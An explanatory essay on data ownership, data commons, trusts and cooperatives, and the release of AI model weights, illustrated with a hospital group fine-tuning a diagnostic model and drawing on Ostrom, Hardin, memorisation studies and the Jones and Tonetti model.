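# Private data, shared data and the release of AI model weights

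## Training data, model weights and what it means to share each

The AI models behind chatbots, image generators and many scientific tools learn from examples. A developer collects a large amount of text, pictures or other data, and a computer processes it, adjusting a very large set of numbers, called the model's weights, until the model does its task well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run or alter the model.

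Training data and model weights are each the subject of a policy dispute. Some people want companies, public bodies and individuals to hold data as private property, while others want the people with a stake in it to govern it together as a data commons, under rules they help make. Some developers publish model weights that anyone can download, including armies, criminals and terrorists, so people disagree about whether the weights of the most capable models should be published. The two disputes began separately but overlap in several places, for example in the claim that a model built from shared data should itself be shared.

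### From data to weights

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that governments set up after a 2023 summit on AI safety, describes making a model as a series of stages. Developers first collect examples, largely from the internet. They remove duplicates, filter out some harmful or private material and put the rest into a standard format.

Developers then pretrain the model, which is a network of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between two units has a strength, called a weight. The network receives an example and produces an output, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. For a language model, the task is usually to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers repeat this over billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised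 chips. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, and it changes the same weights. A developer may use it to make a model better at reading X-rays or to train it to refuse requests for help with weapons. Someone else who has the weights can use the same method to remove the refusals.

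Finally, the developer builds a product around the model. ChatGPT, for instance, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other software. Such systems often include filters that block harmful requests or answers. A person who downloads a model's weights does not get the filters that run on the developer's machines.

The example from here on is a group of hospitals that holds the records of several million patients and wants a model that suggests diagnoses from doctors' notes. The group can't afford pretraining, so it downloads a general-purpose model published by another developer and fine-tunes it on the notes. It then has two things outsiders might want, the records and the fine-tuned weights.

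### Degrees of access

A developer has more choices than publishing a model or locking it away. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open, and later writers have adapted the list. In simplified form the steps look like this:

| Access | What an outsider can do | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly | Everything |
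| Service access | Use the model through an app, or send it requests from other software; some services also allow fine-tuning | Monitor use, filter answers, ban accounts, update or withdraw the model |
| Vetted access | Use the model after the developer's approval | Choose the users; remove them, if the weights have stayed with the developer |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study, alter and pass on the model | Publish newer versions |
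| Weights with code and data | All of that, and also inspect and repeat the training | Publish newer versions |

Vetted access covers two different arrangements. Approved users may reach the model through a service, which lets the developer monitor what they do and cut them off. Or they may receive their own copy of the weights after signing an agreement, and the developer then has to trust them to follow it.

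A model with downloadable weights is an open-weight model, whether or not its developer discloses the training data. Many people call such models "open source", but others dispute this usage. Bengio and colleagues note that Meta's Llama models come with restrictive licence terms and without their training code. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) uses "fully open" only for models whose code, weights, training data and documentation are all public.

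In *Unbundling AI Openness*, Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma object to placing models on a single scale from closed to open, because a developer can open or close each component separately. The hospital group, for example, could publish its weights and withhold the records, or let researchers study the records and withhold the model. Sharing one component is also no substitute for sharing another. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, points out that publishing the training data does not by itself enable anyone to recreate the model.

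### Rivalry, exclusion and ownership

Economists sort goods by two properties, both of which are matters of degree. A good is rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if its holder can, at reasonable cost, keep people from using it. *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities* (Hess and Ostrom, 2003) gives examples of the four combinations. A doughnut is both rival and excludable, while a sunset is neither. A country club can turn people away, but one member's enjoyment takes little from another's. An irrigation system is rival because the water one farmer uses is unavailable to the next, but it is hard to keep farmers out.

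Datasets and weights are nonrival. A hundred research teams could use copies of the hospital group's records without leaving the group with fewer. The chips that run a model are rival, which is one reason why access to a service costs money. Data and weights are excludable while the holder keeps them on a locked server, but not once copies are on public websites. Sharing something nonrival can still do harm. Overfishing does damage by using up the fish, whereas a copied medical record does damage when someone reads it, however many copies remain.

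The kind of good does not settle who owns it. Feeny, Berkes and colleagues (1990), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, distinguish four arrangements:

- Open access: nobody has well-defined rights, and anyone may use the resource, as with many ocean fisheries before the twentieth century.
- Private property: a person or company may exclude others and regulate use.
- Communal property: an identifiable community excludes outsiders and regulates use by its own members.
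- State property: the government decides who may use the resource and how.

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues used "commons" to mean communal property, and that is the sense that matters for a data commons. In everyday speech, "the commons" often means something free to all, which is open access. Feeny and colleagues trace many of the misunderstandings in their field to confusion between the two. The same patient records could be private property if a hospital company owned them, state property if a health ministry controlled them, communal property if an association of patients governed them, or open access if a thief posted them online.

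### Sharing the records and sharing the model

Suppose the hospital group is considering two releases, one of the records and one of the fine-tuned weights.

Publishing the records exposes the patients, and to some extent their relatives. The usual precaution is de-identification, the removal of names and other identifying details. According to *De-identification is not enough*, US health-privacy law requires hospitals to redact 18 types of information before they share clinical notes. This protection is limited, because an unusual combination of illnesses, dates and treatments can identify a person even without a name. Publishing the weights exposes the same patients only to the extent that the weights retain their details, but it may also endanger people who were never in the data. That danger is small for a narrow diagnostic model, while a general model that can help with cyberattacks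 could be used to harm anyone with a computer.

Neither a dataset nor a model's weights can be recalled once released. Hosting sites can take a model down, which Bengio and colleagues count as a real barrier to casual misusers, but people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and post them elsewhere. Nor can the developer make those people install a repaired version. The same is true of copies of a dataset. A leaked diagnosis can embarrass a patient for life, whereas newer models overtake an old one, although the old one can still be used for the same harm as before. A group that holds back a release, by contrast, can revisit that decision every year. This difference is the main argument for staged release, in which a developer gives a model to progressively larger groups and looks for trouble before going further.

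If a patient withdraws consent, the hospital group can delete the record from its own dataset, but the weights it trained on that record stay the same until it trains the model again.

Recipients of data and recipients of weights also need different resources to use what they get. A blackmailer needs no equipment to read a medical record, but turning millions of records into a model takes chips, engineers and usually somebody else's base model. With weights, the expensive training has already been done. The recipient needs enough computing power to run the model, which is modest for small models and considerable for the largest, and can then adapt it cheaply. Bengio and colleagues cite researchers who fine-tuned highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples taken from the outputs of stronger models.

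Open weights are attractive to hospitals because they let a hospital use a model without sending its records out. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026), a commentary in favour of open weights, stresses that users can run open-weight models on their own machines, without depending on a distant data centre.

Researchers in England did this with Foresight, a model that learns from past medical events to predict future ones such as heart attacks, according to the British Heart Foundation. *NHS England pauses AI project fed health data of 57m patients* (Ball, 2025) reported that the project used Meta's Llama 2 and that Meta gained no access to patient data. NHS England, which runs the country's public health service, says that the data and the trained model both remain inside its secure computing environment and that only approved researchers can use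 the data. In Digital Health's *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*, NHS England added that results leave this environment only after a member of staff has checked that they could not identify a patient.

Keeping the model private as well as the records makes sense only if someone could extract the records from the weights, which is sometimes partly possible. In *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Qian and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight Llama model of modest size on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven hospitals. The training raised the accuracy of the model's first-choice diagnosis from 48.6 to 54.8 percent. But across 10,000 outputs, the model also reproduced 3,192 pieces of protected health information from the records, including 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

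Those numbers should be read with care because the researchers deliberately left the identifying details in, which a hospital planning a release would not do. Longer prompts also drew out more text from the records. With the longest prompts, 28 percent of the outputs matched a record word for word over 30 consecutive tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The figure was 7 percent for the original model, before any training on these records, so some of the matching is just the stock phrasing of hospital notes. Still, stripping identifiers first would not have removed the whole problem. In 200 outputs that already overlapped with the records, reviewers found 30 identifying details that the automatic detection tool had missed, along with 98 other sensitive items, such as histories of drug use. Stopping the training early would not have avoided the problem either, because memorisation rose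 well before diagnostic accuracy peaked.

In *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models*, Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues (2025) got more reassuring results from a different sort of model, trained on de-identified sequences of medical codes instead of free text. The model did little better than chance at revealing a sensitive diagnosis when given only a patient's age, but noticeably better when given the first 50 codes of the patient's record. A correct prediction can come from general medical patterns rather than a leak, because a good model should infer a likely illness from its symptoms. To tell the two apart, the researchers changed the patient's age and checked whether the prediction collapsed, which would suggest that the model had memorized that patient's record rather than learned a general pattern. They were more worried about patients with rare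 diagnoses and those over 85, who are easier to identify.

In both studies, an attacker who already knows a good deal about a patient can extract more. Tonekaboni and colleagues designed their tests for models that outsiders can reach only by sending prompts, but someone who has downloaded the weights can make unlimited attempts unobserved. One possible remedy is differential privacy, a way of training that limits how much any single record can affect the weights. *Learning to Diagnose Privately* applies it to models that classify radiology reports. Without such protection, and tests to confirm that it works, the hospital group would be unwise to assume that withholding the records makes the weights safe to publish.

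### Who decides, and how widely

Schlager and Ostrom's *Property-Rights Regimes and Natural Resources* (1992) separates the right to use a resource from the right to make the rules for its use. Alaskan salmon fishers with a permit could fish and could sell the permit, but had no direct part in setting the rules of the fishery. A researcher with a login to the hospital group's records is in much the same position. If the patients elect a board that can give logins to every university in the country or to nobody, they have a say in the rules even if none of them ever opens a file.

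Who decides about a resource and how widely it is available are separate questions. Meta alone decided to publish Llama. People who download it can change their own copies, but they have no vote on what Meta trains next or whether Meta publishes it. *Open Access and Information Commons* (2020) observes that a state can open a resource to everybody, as it does with a lighthouse, or ration it. A commons in Ostrom's sense keeps non-members out. Some proposals change only who decides. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) would have regulators, instead of developers, run the tiers of access to advanced models, which by itself does not determine how many people can use the models.

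NHS England paused the Foresight AI project in 2025, although it had guarded the patient records and the model about as closely as anyone could. According to HSJ's *Major AI project paused over patient data concerns*, the concern was how the project had used the primary care records of 57 million people for training. Ball reported that the project may not have had the correct permissions.

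## The theory of the commons and its extension to data, 1968 to 2019

The dispute over Foresight was about who may decide how to use a resource in which many people have a stake. Scholars had debated that question for decades, mostly as it applied to pastures, fisheries and irrigation canals, before anyone trained a model on medical records. Proposals to govern data as a commons take much of their vocabulary from that work.

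### Hardin's pasture

The best-known argument comes from the biologist Garrett Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*. Hardin asked readers to picture a pasture open to all and reasoned as follows:

1. Each herder tries to keep as many cattle as possible.
2. For centuries this may do no lasting harm, because war, poaching and disease keep the numbers of people and animals below what the land can support.
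3. Once society becomes stable, those checks weaken and the pasture fills up.
4. A herder who adds an animal still receives all the proceeds from it but bears only part of the damage from overgrazing, because all the herders share that damage.
5. Every herder therefore adds another animal, and then another, until they have ruined the pasture.

Suppose ten herders share a pasture that is already full. One more cow is worth $100 to its owner, but it eats grass that the other animals need and so lowers the value of the herds by $150, or $15 per herder. The owner gains $85 overall, while the other nine herders lose $135 between them. If all ten add a cow, each gains $100 and loses $150, so everyone is $50 worse off. A herder who added no cow while the others did would do worse still, losing $135.

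Hardin used the pasture as a metaphor for overpopulation, but many readers took it as a guide to managing natural resources. Ostrom (1990), in *Governing the Commons*, quotes Hardin writing a decade later that the only alternatives were "a private enterprise system" and "socialism". In the example, private property would mean fencing off ten plots, so a herder who overstocked one would bear the whole $150. Under state control, an official would set the size of each herd and fine anyone who exceeded it. A fine above $85 would make the extra cow unprofitable.

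### Ostrom's reply

Ostrom objected that Hardin had described open access rather than communal property. Many real pastures and fisheries belong to a group whose members know each other, talk and can change the rules. Ostrom argued that private property and state control are not the only solutions, and that each has problems Hardin's followers had overlooked. She did not claim that communal management always succeeds, and *Governing the Commons* includes several cases in which it failed.

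Ostrom used a game with two herders to show the problem with state control. If both respect the limit, each earns 10 units of profit, and if both overgraze, each earns nothing. If only one overgrazes, that herder earns 11 and the other loses 1. Each herder therefore does better by overgrazing, whatever the other does. A government fine of 2 units removes this incentive if officials always fine the herders who overgraze and no one else.

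Now suppose that officials fine an overgrazer only 70 percent of the time and wrongly fine a law-abiding herder 30 percent of the time. When the other herder respects the limit, respecting it too brings an average of 10 − (0.3 × 2) = 9.4, while overgrazing brings 11 − (0.7 × 2) = 9.6. So both herders overgraze again and, after fines, each loses 1.4 on average, which is worse than having no government. With a fine of this size, officials have to be right more than 75 percent of the time for the policy to work.

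Dividing the pasture has a different weakness. Rain may fall on one half this year and the other half next year, so a dry year can ruin a herder with a fixed plot, whereas a shared pasture would have spread the loss across the group. Fish in the sea would also be hard to fence off.

A fishery at Alanya in Turkey, an example Ostrom took from the work of Fikret Berkes, shows a third approach. About 100 fishers had been fighting over the best sites. In the 1970s, members of a local cooperative began to experiment with a rota. Each September the fishers list the usable sites and draw lots for them. Every day until January each boat moves one site to the east, and after that the boats move west, so everyone gets a turn at the good sites. The system needs few inspectors, because a fisher whose turn it is at a good site will be there early and notice an intruder.

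Ostrom also studied mountain villages in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, some of which had lasted for centuries. Their rules differed widely, but eight features recurred, the eighth only in the larger systems. The table applies each feature to the hospital group's records, assuming that the patients and hospitals now govern them together.

| Design principle | What Ostrom found | A matching rule for the records |
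|---|---|---|
| Clear boundaries | People know who may use the resource and where it ends | Publish a list of member hospitals, approved users and the types of record in the pool |
| Rules that fit local conditions | Limits on use suit the resource and match what users contribute | Check requests for rare-disease records more strictly; charge heavy users more |
| Collective choice | Most people affected by the rules can help change them | Let patients and hospitals vote on who may train models |
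| Monitoring | Monitors are users or answer to them | Appoint auditors whom members can dismiss, and give them the log of every query |
| Graduated sanctions | Penalties depend on the seriousness and context of the offence | Warn a researcher for a careless slip, suspend for a second, ban for deliberate misuse |
| Conflict resolution | Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | Give patients a complaints panel that doesn't require a lawyer |
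| Right to organise | The government does not challenge the group's right to make rules | Obtain legal recognition, so that a ministry cannot simply overrule the members |
| Nested layers | Small groups handle local matters and larger ones handle shared matters | Let each hospital correct its own records and a joint board decide on access |

Ostrom called her list of eight features speculative. She had selected the cases because they had endured, so they could not by themselves show that the features caused the success. In the opening chapter of a book on knowledge as a commons, Hess and Ostrom (2007) added that failed systems lacked these features, but warned that the list came from small groups with similar members and was not a prescription.

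In Ostrom's account, monitoring and mild penalties matter because most people will follow a rule as long as they believe most others do. An occasional breach need not destroy that belief. During the depression of the 1930s, nearly everyone in one Japanese village stole wood from the shared forest. Inspectors kept quiet out of sympathy, the thieves tried to limit what they took, and the forest survived.

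This part of the theory is the hardest to transfer to data. A boat at someone else's fishing site is easy to see, but the hospital group cannot see what a researcher does with a file at home. It can monitor use only while the records stay on machines it controls. Banning a researcher does not recover copies they have already taken.

### What can run short when copying is free

A bigger difficulty is that data is nonrival, so nothing corresponds to the grass that Hardin's herders use up. Hess and Ostrom accepted this point, writing that open access to land can deplete it, whereas open access to good information usually benefits everyone.

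Their case for treating knowledge as a commons rests on distinguishing between ideas, the artifacts that express them (such as articles and databases), and the facilities that store the artifacts (such as libraries and computer networks). An idea never runs out, but facilities cost money and need staff. Garrido-Merchán (2026) applies the argument to training data in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the labour and equipment needed to curate, document and host a dataset are limited, as is the effort available to defend its licence. In the hospital group, somebody has to convert the notes to a common format and find out which laboratory reported blood sugar in the wrong units. If nobody does this, every team that uses the file gets worse results.

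A commons can also receive too few contributions. Hess and Ostrom gave the example of a university repository, an online archive where academics are expected to deposit their papers. The free-riders are the academics who don't deposit theirs. Outsiders who download papers are not free-riding, since their use makes the archive more valuable. The University of Kansas urged its staff to contribute but did not require them to, and a year later its repository held only about 650 records. Hess and Ostrom had the same trouble with their own archive of research on the commons. It held 1,202 items by July 2006, but its staff and conference organisers had submitted most of them, with the authors' permission.

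Academics had good reason to contribute their papers, because papers that anyone can read online tend to attract more citations. Hess and Ostrom concluded that many academics did not know about the benefits and that a formal requirement might work better than encouragement. Such a requirement seems closer to Hardin's coercion than to the Turkish fishers' rota, but it is compatible with both if the academics vote for it themselves.

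Hess and Ostrom also revised the list of property rights that Schlager and Ostrom had drawn up for fisheries to include a right to contribute to the resource and a right to remove one's own contributions. Both matter for data because a patient may want to add a missing diagnosis to the pool or take a record out of it, and neither action has an obvious parallel in fishing.

### The anticommons and peer production

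Hardin worried about resources with too many users, none of whom could exclude the others. In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller drew attention to the opposite problem, the "anticommons", in which so many people can block the use of a resource that hardly anyone uses it. Hess and Ostrom describe how the idea applies to biomedical research, where a scientist may need permission from many patent holders.

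The same thing can happen with data. Suppose a useful diagnostic model needs records from 40 hospitals, each of which can refuse. If each hospital independently has a 95 percent chance of agreeing, the chance that all 40 agree is 0.95 to the 40th power, or about 13 percent. The project will probably fail even though nearly every hospital supports it. If the model would work almost as well with records from any 35 of them, the problem largely disappears, so the anticommons is most serious when no owner's contribution can be replaced.

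A shared institution can reduce the number of vetoes by negotiating once for everybody, which is a reason for a data commons separate from preventing overuse. Strong individual rights over data, which many people want for privacy, add vetoes and so can make useful pooling harder unless people have some way to exercise those rights together.

The legal scholar Yochai Benkler offered a more optimistic account of what people can do without owners or managers. In 2002 Benkler described "peer production", in which large numbers of people build something together without relying on a firm to direct them or a market to pay them. Free and open-source software is the standard example. In Garrido-Merchán's summary, Benkler thought that this could outperform firms and markets under three conditions:

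- People can work on separate parts of the project independently.
- The parts are small and vary in size, so that someone with ten minutes can help as well as someone with ten days.
- Combining the contributions costs little.

Some datasets meet these conditions. OpenStreetMap, a free map of the world that volunteers edit, has nearly five million registered users, according to the Open Data Policy Lab's *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons*. One person can add a footpath without waiting for anyone else. Mozilla's Common Voice collects recordings of speech from the public in much the same way. Hospital records are a poor fit because volunteers cannot create them in their spare time and combining records from different computer systems is expensive.

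The term "peer production" refers to how people make a resource, not to who governs it. For example, thousands of volunteers could record their voices for a dataset while a small board decided where to publish it.

### Data trusts and data cooperatives

By 2019 researchers had proposed two main kinds of institution for governing personal data collectively. One was the data trust, which Lawrence first suggested in 2016 and which Delacroix and Lawrence developed in detail in *Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019). Their starting point was that people already have legal rights over data about themselves but rarely use them. Europe's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to see their data and, in some circumstances, to have it deleted or moved to another company. But a single person who threatens to use these rights has little bargaining power.

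In a data trust, many people would hand these rights to an independent trustee. If a drug company wanted the hospital group's records, the trustee could negotiate terms on behalf of a million patients. If the company broke the terms, the trustee could demand that it delete all their records. Delacroix and Lawrence compared this to the land societies of nineteenth-century Britain, whose members pooled money to buy the land they needed to qualify for the vote.

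Under trust law, trustees may charge for their work, but they owe undivided loyalty to the beneficiaries and cannot otherwise profit from the trust. A trustee who is sued has to prove good conduct, whereas normally the person suing has to prove misconduct. Delacroix and Lawrence rejected the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that companies collecting data accept similar duties, because a company also has duties to its shareholders. They compared such a company to a doctor who earns commission on prescriptions.

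A report for the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, concluded that data is not property in the sense that trust law requires. Delacroix and Lawrence replied that a data trust would hold rights over data instead of the data itself, much as a trust can hold the right to be paid by a bank. This answers the objection well but exposes another problem, because in 2019 people could not delegate their GDPR rights of access, deletion and transfer to a third party. The full proposal therefore needed a change in the law.

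Thomas Hardjono and Alex Pentland proposed data cooperatives in the same year. Garrido-Merchán compares their model to a credit union, a bank that its customers own. Members each keep copies of their data in a personal data store and decide what the cooperative may use. The cooperative analyses the combined data for the members' benefit. Drivers for a ride-hailing company, for example, could pool their trip records to find out whether the company pays some of them less than others for similar journeys.

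| | Data trust | Data cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Who holds legal control? | Independent trustees, who exercise the members' data rights | The members, who keep ownership of their data; the cooperative has legal duties to them |
| Who votes? | It depends on the trust's terms, which may require constant consultation or very little | The members, under bylaws that they have agreed |
| How do members leave? | They switch to another trust, if the law lets the trustee move and delete their data | They remove their data from the store or restrict access to it |
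| Who pays? | Public bodies or private backers | Members, donors and customers, in varying proportions |

Delacroix and Lawrence allowed for data trusts that operate much like cooperatives, so the distinction between the two is not sharp. Leaving either a trust or a cooperative is only partly effective, because it does not change models already trained on the member's data.

Delacroix and Lawrence wanted many trusts with different policies, so that people could choose one that matched their aims and attitude to risk. Some trusts would share data freely for the public good, and others would seek the highest financial return.

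### How well the comparison holds

The economist Mancur Olson had argued in 1965 that people have little reason to contribute to something they will benefit from anyway, unless the group is small or something compels them. His argument applies strongly to pooled data. If the hospital group's records produce a better diagnostic model, a patient who refused to share a record benefits as much as one who agreed, and takes none of the privacy risk. The group could reserve the model for members, but that would withhold it from others who could use it at almost no cost to the group.

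It is also hard to define who belongs to a data commons, especially on the open web. A fishing cooperative can list its boats, but a discussion on a public website involves the people who wrote it, the people they wrote about, the moderators and the site's owner, and anyone can copy the page without joining anything. Hess and Ostrom found that it is much harder to identify the community behind a knowledge commons than the one behind a fishery. Membership is easier to define for Indigenous peoples who claim collective control over data about themselves, because the community exists before the dataset.

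Weak boundaries also reduce the members' bargaining power. If 5,000 cooking websites formed a trust and withheld their recipes, an AI developer could use recipes from other sites. A trust that controlled most of a country's records of a rare disease would have far more power. The case for trusts and cooperatives is therefore stronger for specialised data that is hard to replace than for ordinary public text.

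Few people may want to take part. Delacroix and Lawrence cite research in which some large organisations reported that nobody had ever asked to see their own data, although people had had the right to do so for more than fifteen years. This supports their case for letting a trustee act on people's behalf, but it also suggests that many members of a trust or cooperative would ignore its elections. If 2 percent of a million members voted, just over 10,000 people could decide what happened to everyone's data, and the staff who drafted the proposals would have even more influence.

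Ostrom's irrigators dealt with this danger by watching the guards they employed and firing those who slacked. Members of a data trust can go to court, but they first have to discover that the trustee has done wrong. Funders can gain influence too. For *Towards a Sustainable Data Commons Ecosystem*, Méndez de Andés and Sonmez interviewed leaders of open data projects in 12 countries and concluded that a data commons should not depend only on outside funders. The OpenStreetMap Foundation, which supports the map, lets its members help set its direction and can waive the membership fee for active contributors, so that people who give time instead of money can have a say.

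There is little evidence yet on whether such bodies last. The Open Data Policy Lab collected more than 60 examples of data commons, using a broader definition that includes government repositories, and compared the funding of ten. *All of Us*, an American health research programme, received a ten-year commitment of $1.5 billion from the US government, starting in 2016. POSMO, a Swiss cooperative that collects data on how people travel, started with a grant from a charitable fund in 2021, sells shares to its members and carries out projects with partners such as the city of Zurich. The comparison did not cover whether any of these arrangements could be sustained. Some of the Spanish irrigation systems had been running for centuries when Ostrom studied them, and no data cooperative has existed for nearly as long.

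## The case for private ownership of data and its critics, 2018 to 2020

While Delacroix, Lawrence and others were designing institutions to govern data collectively, some economists argued for private ownership. This could mean that a company owns the data it collects, as a shop owns its sales ledger, or that people own the data about themselves and sell it to companies. If the hospital group owned its records, it could decide on its own to sell them to an AI developer, within the limits of privacy law, but if the patients owned them, the developer would have to buy them from the patients.

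The economists Jones and Tonetti (2019) used a mathematical model in *Nonrivalry and the Economics of Data* to compare ownership of data by firms with ownership by the people it describes, and found that the second worked better. Their critics doubted that individual ownership could work at all, because data about one person often reveals something about another.

### Why companies might own what they collect

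Useful data often costs money to produce. Waymo, which develops self-driving cars, built artificial towns to test its cars and record the results. If it had to give those recordings to its competitors, it would have less reason to build the towns. In slides from March 2020, Jones and Tonetti listed this weaker incentive among the drawbacks of forcing companies to share data. Forced sharing would also weaken the incentive to clean and label data. For example, a hospital that pays specialists to mark the tumours on 10,000 scans may want to recover the expense by selling access.

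An Illinois court accepted a related argument in 1995, in *Dwyer v. American Express*. Cardholders had sued the company for selling their names to merchants. The court said that a single name was worth almost nothing and that American Express had created the value by sorting the names into lists. In an essay on TeachPrivacy, the law professor Daniel Solove says the court missed the point. He thinks the cardholders objected to having no power over what the company did with their data, and that a share of the proceeds would not have changed that.

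Another argument for private ownership is security. When one company holds the only copy of a dataset, it can encrypt the file and record who opens it, and a victim of a leak knows whom to sue. If 50 companies have bought copies, a thief has 50 places to try, and the victim may never learn which company leaked the data.

These arguments have limits. Much data is a by-product of something the company would do anyway. Tesla's cars record their journeys as people drive them, and doctors write notes to treat patients. Exclusive rights are therefore easier to justify for the labelled scans than for the notes. Responsibility also doesn't depend on ownership, since a law can hold a company liable for a leak regardless of who owns the records.

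### Why people might own data about themselves

An owner can refuse to sell, so ownership would give legal force to consent. Ownership might even increase the supply of data. Jones and Tonetti cite Amalia Miller and Catherine Tucker, who found that genetic testing spreads more readily when people can control who else sees their results.

Ownership would also entitle people to payment. In their 2018 book *Radical Markets*, the legal scholar Eric Posner and the economist Glen Weyl proposed treating "data as labor". Someone who tags a photograph or corrects a machine translation does work that a technology company needs, but the company treats the result as if no one had worked to produce it. Jones and Tonetti summarise the complaint as people being paid too little for their data, perhaps because the companies have market power. A handful of large buyers deal with millions of unorganised sellers,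 who accept a free email account in return. Posner and Weyl wanted these sellers to form unions to bargain for them.

Data differs from labour in two ways. A person can sell the same data to many companies, whereas a worker can sell an hour to only one employer, and this difference favours the seller of data. But Cong, Xie and Zhang (2021), in *Knowledge Accumulation, Privacy, and Growth in a Data Economy*, point out that firms can own data and cannot own labour. A company whose users go on strike still has the data they supplied before, whereas a factory stops when its workers walk out.

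### What a single record is worth

Suppose ten hospitals each have 10,000 labelled scans, and a diagnostic model's error rate is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of scans it is trained on. A hospital that trains a model on its own scans gets an error rate of 10 percent. If the hospitals pool their scans, they have ten times as many to train on, and every hospital gets a model with an error rate of 10/√10, or about 3.2 percent.

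The square root is a common rule in statistics, but machine learning does not always follow it. Jones and Tonetti report research on Amazon that found sales forecasts for a product improved with the square root of the number of weeks of data, while adding more products from the same category hardly helped. For image recognition, they made five estimates from published results of how fast errors fall as data grows, and the average was much slower than the square root rule. At that average rate, pooling would reduce the hospitals' error from 10 percent to only about 8.3 percent. Pooling also helps less if one hospital's patients or scanners differ greatly from another's.

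Even at the faster rate, individual patients would not earn much. If each percentage point of error costs the ten hospitals together $1 million a year, pooling saves them about $6.8 million a year. Yet once the pool contains 100,000 scans, one more scan reduces the annual cost by only about $16. A buyer who negotiates with patients one at a time has no reason to offer any of them more than $16, or $1.6 million for the whole pool. A union that could withhold all 100,000 scans could bargain for a larger share of the savings.

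The case for paying people individually for their data is weak where there are many similar records. Solove expects a typical royalty to be about the price of a pack of gum. The word "labor" in Posner and Weyl's phrase "data as labor" matters mostly because it suggests a union.

### The Jones and Tonetti model

Jones and Tonetti wanted to know which kind of ownership would get data used widely while still respecting privacy. Their imaginary economy contains many firms, each with its own product. A firm's output depends on its data, *D*, and its workers, *L*:

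output = *D*^η × *L*

The exponent η measures how strongly output depends on data. Jones and Tonetti set it at 0.06, based mainly on a guess that data accounts for about 5 percent of the economy. At that value, a firm that doubles its data and keeps the same staff produces about 4 percent more, because 2 to the power 0.06 is about 1.04.

Every sale generates one unit of data, in the way that every mile driven tells a carmaker something about driving. A firm can learn from its own customers and from other firms' customers:

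*D* = α × (own data) + (1 − α) × (data from other firms)

Suppose α is one half and a firm generates one unit of data in an economy with 100 other firms like it. If nobody shares, *D* is 0.5. If everybody shares everything, *D* is 0.5 + 50 = 50.5, which is 101 times as much, and the firm's output rises by about 32 percent with no extra workers. All the other firms get the same increase from the same data, because data is nonrival. The extra output then generates more data, which raises output a little further.

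Sharing data reduces people's privacy. In the main example, people dislike all firms having all their data as much as losing 10 percent of their consumption.

Firms in the model also have a reason to hoard data. A firm that sells its data earns some money but helps a competitor to replace it. Jones and Tonetti assume that a firm that sold all its data would be replaced at a rate of 20 percent a year, so it would last five years on average. For the owners of a company worth $1 billion, the expected loss is roughly $200 million a year. The public loses much less, because another firm takes over and the product stays on sale. The owners therefore withhold data that would do more good if it were used more widely.

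The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Is data nonrivalrous* argues that Jones and Tonetti's results depend on how they define data and rivalry. The objection has some merit, because a company that sells its dataset loses the advantage of being the only one to have it, even though it keeps a copy. But Jones and Tonetti include that loss in their model, and it is the reason firms in the model hoard data.

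They compared three legal arrangements with the best possible outcome. The last column shows welfare, which combines consumption and privacy, as a percentage of its level in the best possible outcome.

| Arrangement | Data the collecting firm uses | Data other firms use | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible outcome | 56% | 56% | 100% |
| Consumers own data | 49% | 49% | 99.5% |
| Firms own data | 100% | 13% | 92.5% |
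| Firms own data but may not sell it | 100% | 0% | 39.6% |

Firms use all the data they hold, because consumers' loss of privacy doesn't hurt them, but they sell little of it. Consumers take their own privacy into account and willingly sell to competing firms. They sell slightly less than is ideal, because firms with market power pay too little for data.

The startling result for the ban depends heavily on how many firms are assumed to learn from one another. With the numbers that Jones and Tonetti chose, the economy has between 84,000 and 100,000 firms, and all of them can learn equally well from one another, so a bakery's sales records would help to improve a self-driving car. Jones and Tonetti acknowledge that the model fits a single industry, such as radiology, better than a whole economy, and they present the figures as illustrations. If a firm had only 100 useful partners, as in the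 example above, full sharing would raise output by about a third, whereas in Jones and Tonetti's example consumption is twice as high under consumer ownership as under the ban. The research on Amazon also suggests that data about other products may add little.

The ranking of the other two arrangements is more robust. Jones and Tonetti tried a wide range of values for the importance of data, the cost of lost privacy and the risk of replacement. In some cases, where firms had little fear of replacement and people cared a great deal about privacy, firm ownership came out ahead, but never by more than about 0.7 percent.

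### What makes consumer ownership do well

The model's favourable result for consumer ownership depends heavily on the assumption that consumers cannot promise to sell their data to only one firm. If they could, Tesla would offer a cheaper car to anyone who gave it exclusive rights, most buyers might accept, and the data would end up as closely guarded as before. The economist Ronald Coase had argued that when people can bargain freely and at no cost, a resource ends up being used in the same way whoever owns it at the start. Jones and Tonetti deliberately rule out that bargain. They suggest that a law against exclusive contracts could do the same in practice, so their result applies to consumer ownership combined with such a law.

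Without one, Solove's main objection to ownership is hard to answer. People can sell property, and companies set the terms of their services, so a company could require customers to sign over their data before opening an account. Customers might end up with less protection than they have now, because a buyer with full title could insist that they also give up their rights to delete the data or withdraw consent. Where privacy laws grant those rights today, a company cannot make people give them up.

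The model also treats data as a free by-product of sales. This leaves out the best argument for firm ownership, that companies need exclusive rights to recover the cost of collecting and labelling data. Consumer ownership would look worse in an economy where companies had to pay to produce much of their data, for example by building artificial towns or having scans labelled by hand.

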